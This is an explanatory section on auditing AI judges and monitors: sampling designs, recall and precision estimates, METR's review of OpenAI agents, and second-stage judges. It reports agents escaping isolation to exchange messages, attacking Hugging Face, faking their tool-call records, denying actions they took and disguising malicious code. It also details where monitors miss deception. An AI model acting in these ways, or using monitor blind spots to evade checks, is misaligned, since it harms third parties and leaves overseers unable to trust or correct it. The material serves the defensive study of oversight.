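Published audits of automated judges involve the same trade-off between common and rare cases. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 flagged violations, such as misstating a policy, in 27% to 78% of the customer service runs that a benchmark counted as successes. The table compares four audits, none of which examined a mass screen for deception. Huyut's is the closest, because its judges looked for messages that misrepresent what the agent did.

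| Audit | Items people checked | How the researchers chose them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohl and colleagues | 742 | Up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged per benchmark | Recall 17% to 93%, precision 12% to 69% |
| Huyut | 100 of 3,120 | 50 flagged by at least one of two judges, 50 by neither | Close agreement on denied actions (kappa 0.81 and 0.92) |
| Lim and Neo | 30 of 1,200 | For each of three judges, four flagged, three unflagged, three borderline | Precision 100%, 100% and 55%, recall 100% |
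| Cao and colleagues | 131 | Runs the judge had marked as corrupt successes | Typical violations of each model |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Checking only flagged items, as Cao and colleagues did, can reveal false positives but not missed cases. The other three audits included many flagged items because a random sample would have contained few real cases.

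Estimating recall from that design requires weighting. In Mohl and colleagues' sample, a GPT-5.4 scanner caught 14 of the 20 tasks with ambiguous answer formats, or 70%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many more transcripts than each flagged one. After weighting, the estimated recall was 25% (95% confidence interval 13% to 51%).

A perfect score in a small audit is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. Lim and Neo audited three cases that the judge of unrequested edits had not flagged, and each represented roughly 80 others. If one of the three had been a miss, the estimated recall would have dropped from 100% to below 40%. Even seven correct flags out of seven would be compatible with a true precision of 65%.

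Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed flaws of each type to estimate recall well, but even after sampling many flagged transcripts, they had between 10 and 62 of each type. Collecting 100 by random sampling would take 1,000 reviews at a prevalence of 10%, and 50,000 reviews, or 25,000 hours, at the invented screen's base rate of 0.2%.

Their reviewers could also see the scanners' output while grading, which may have biased the human grades towards the scanners' grades and made the scanners look better. In the audits by Huyut and by Lim and Neo, the person checking did not know the judge's verdict.

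### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a review with far too much material to read. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

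Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about eight minutes per transcript. Reading a million tokens takes nearly 50 hours. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of API credits, or about $300 per transcript.

The agents ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or evade security checks. Precision and recall both varied. A search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of their own tool calls, but it missed several cases the investigators already knew about. An earlier search for deception had found none of this faking.

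The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. Running more searches would not have helped, because three people could read only so much. The investigators think that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an unaided investigation would have been infeasible in six days.

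Random sampling worked well for checking whether the transcripts covered most of the relevant activity. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an agent trace each to its source. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely sender of six more. This supports their conclusion that the agents in the dataset wrote the great majority of the messages. A sample of 100 was enough because they were checking for something common, but it could not have ruled out a rare kind of deception.

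### When a second automated stage saves labour

Auditors can put a second judge between the screen and the reviewers. Suppose it receives the 1,148 leads from the loose screen and passes on 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones. Reviewers then get 235 leads, 135 of them deceptive, and review time falls from 574 hours to about 117. Raising the first detector's threshold to 3.0 instead would also leave about 235 leads, but only 100 of them would be deceptive, 35 fewer than with the second judge.

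The gain depends on how well the second judge separates deceptive from honest transcripts among the leads. The first detector has already wrongly flagged those honest transcripts, so a judge that does well on ordinary traffic may do badly on them. If the judge sent 90% of both kinds on to human reviewers, it would cut their work by 10% and lose 10% of the true leads. The auditor should therefore measure the judge's error rates on reviewed leads and have people check a sample of the leads it rejects.

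In one version of Huyut's experiment, a second copy of the agent's model checked each action before the agent could take it. Rule violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of runs, and the agents didn't wrongly refuse more requests. Correct handling of unauthorised payments rose from 69% to 88%, but correct handling of customers' right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days stayed at 67%. Huyut suggests that the reviewing model made the same date error as the agent.

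METR's investigators had a similar experience with an attacking agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent to summarise the submission did not make clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second one, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. Both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents that took part in the attack.

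A different model can correct some of the first model's errors. In Mohl and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 mistook the ordinary back-and-forth of a customer service benchmark for leaked information, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. However, both models wrongly flagged almost all the transcripts from a hacking benchmark as showing access to forbidden information, probably because looking for such information is part of the task. Neither model could correct the other on these transcripts because both lacked the same context.

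A second stage is most useful when it examines evidence that the first did not. For date limits and similar rules, Huyut recommends ordinary code instead of another model. Code can also compare an agent's claims with its tool log at almost no cost, but it finds only the falsehoods that someone has written a rule for. Huyut's rule for catching agents that claimed to have completed actions they never took matched only 0.1% of runs. The agents' most common falsehood was denying an action they had taken, and detecting it required judges.
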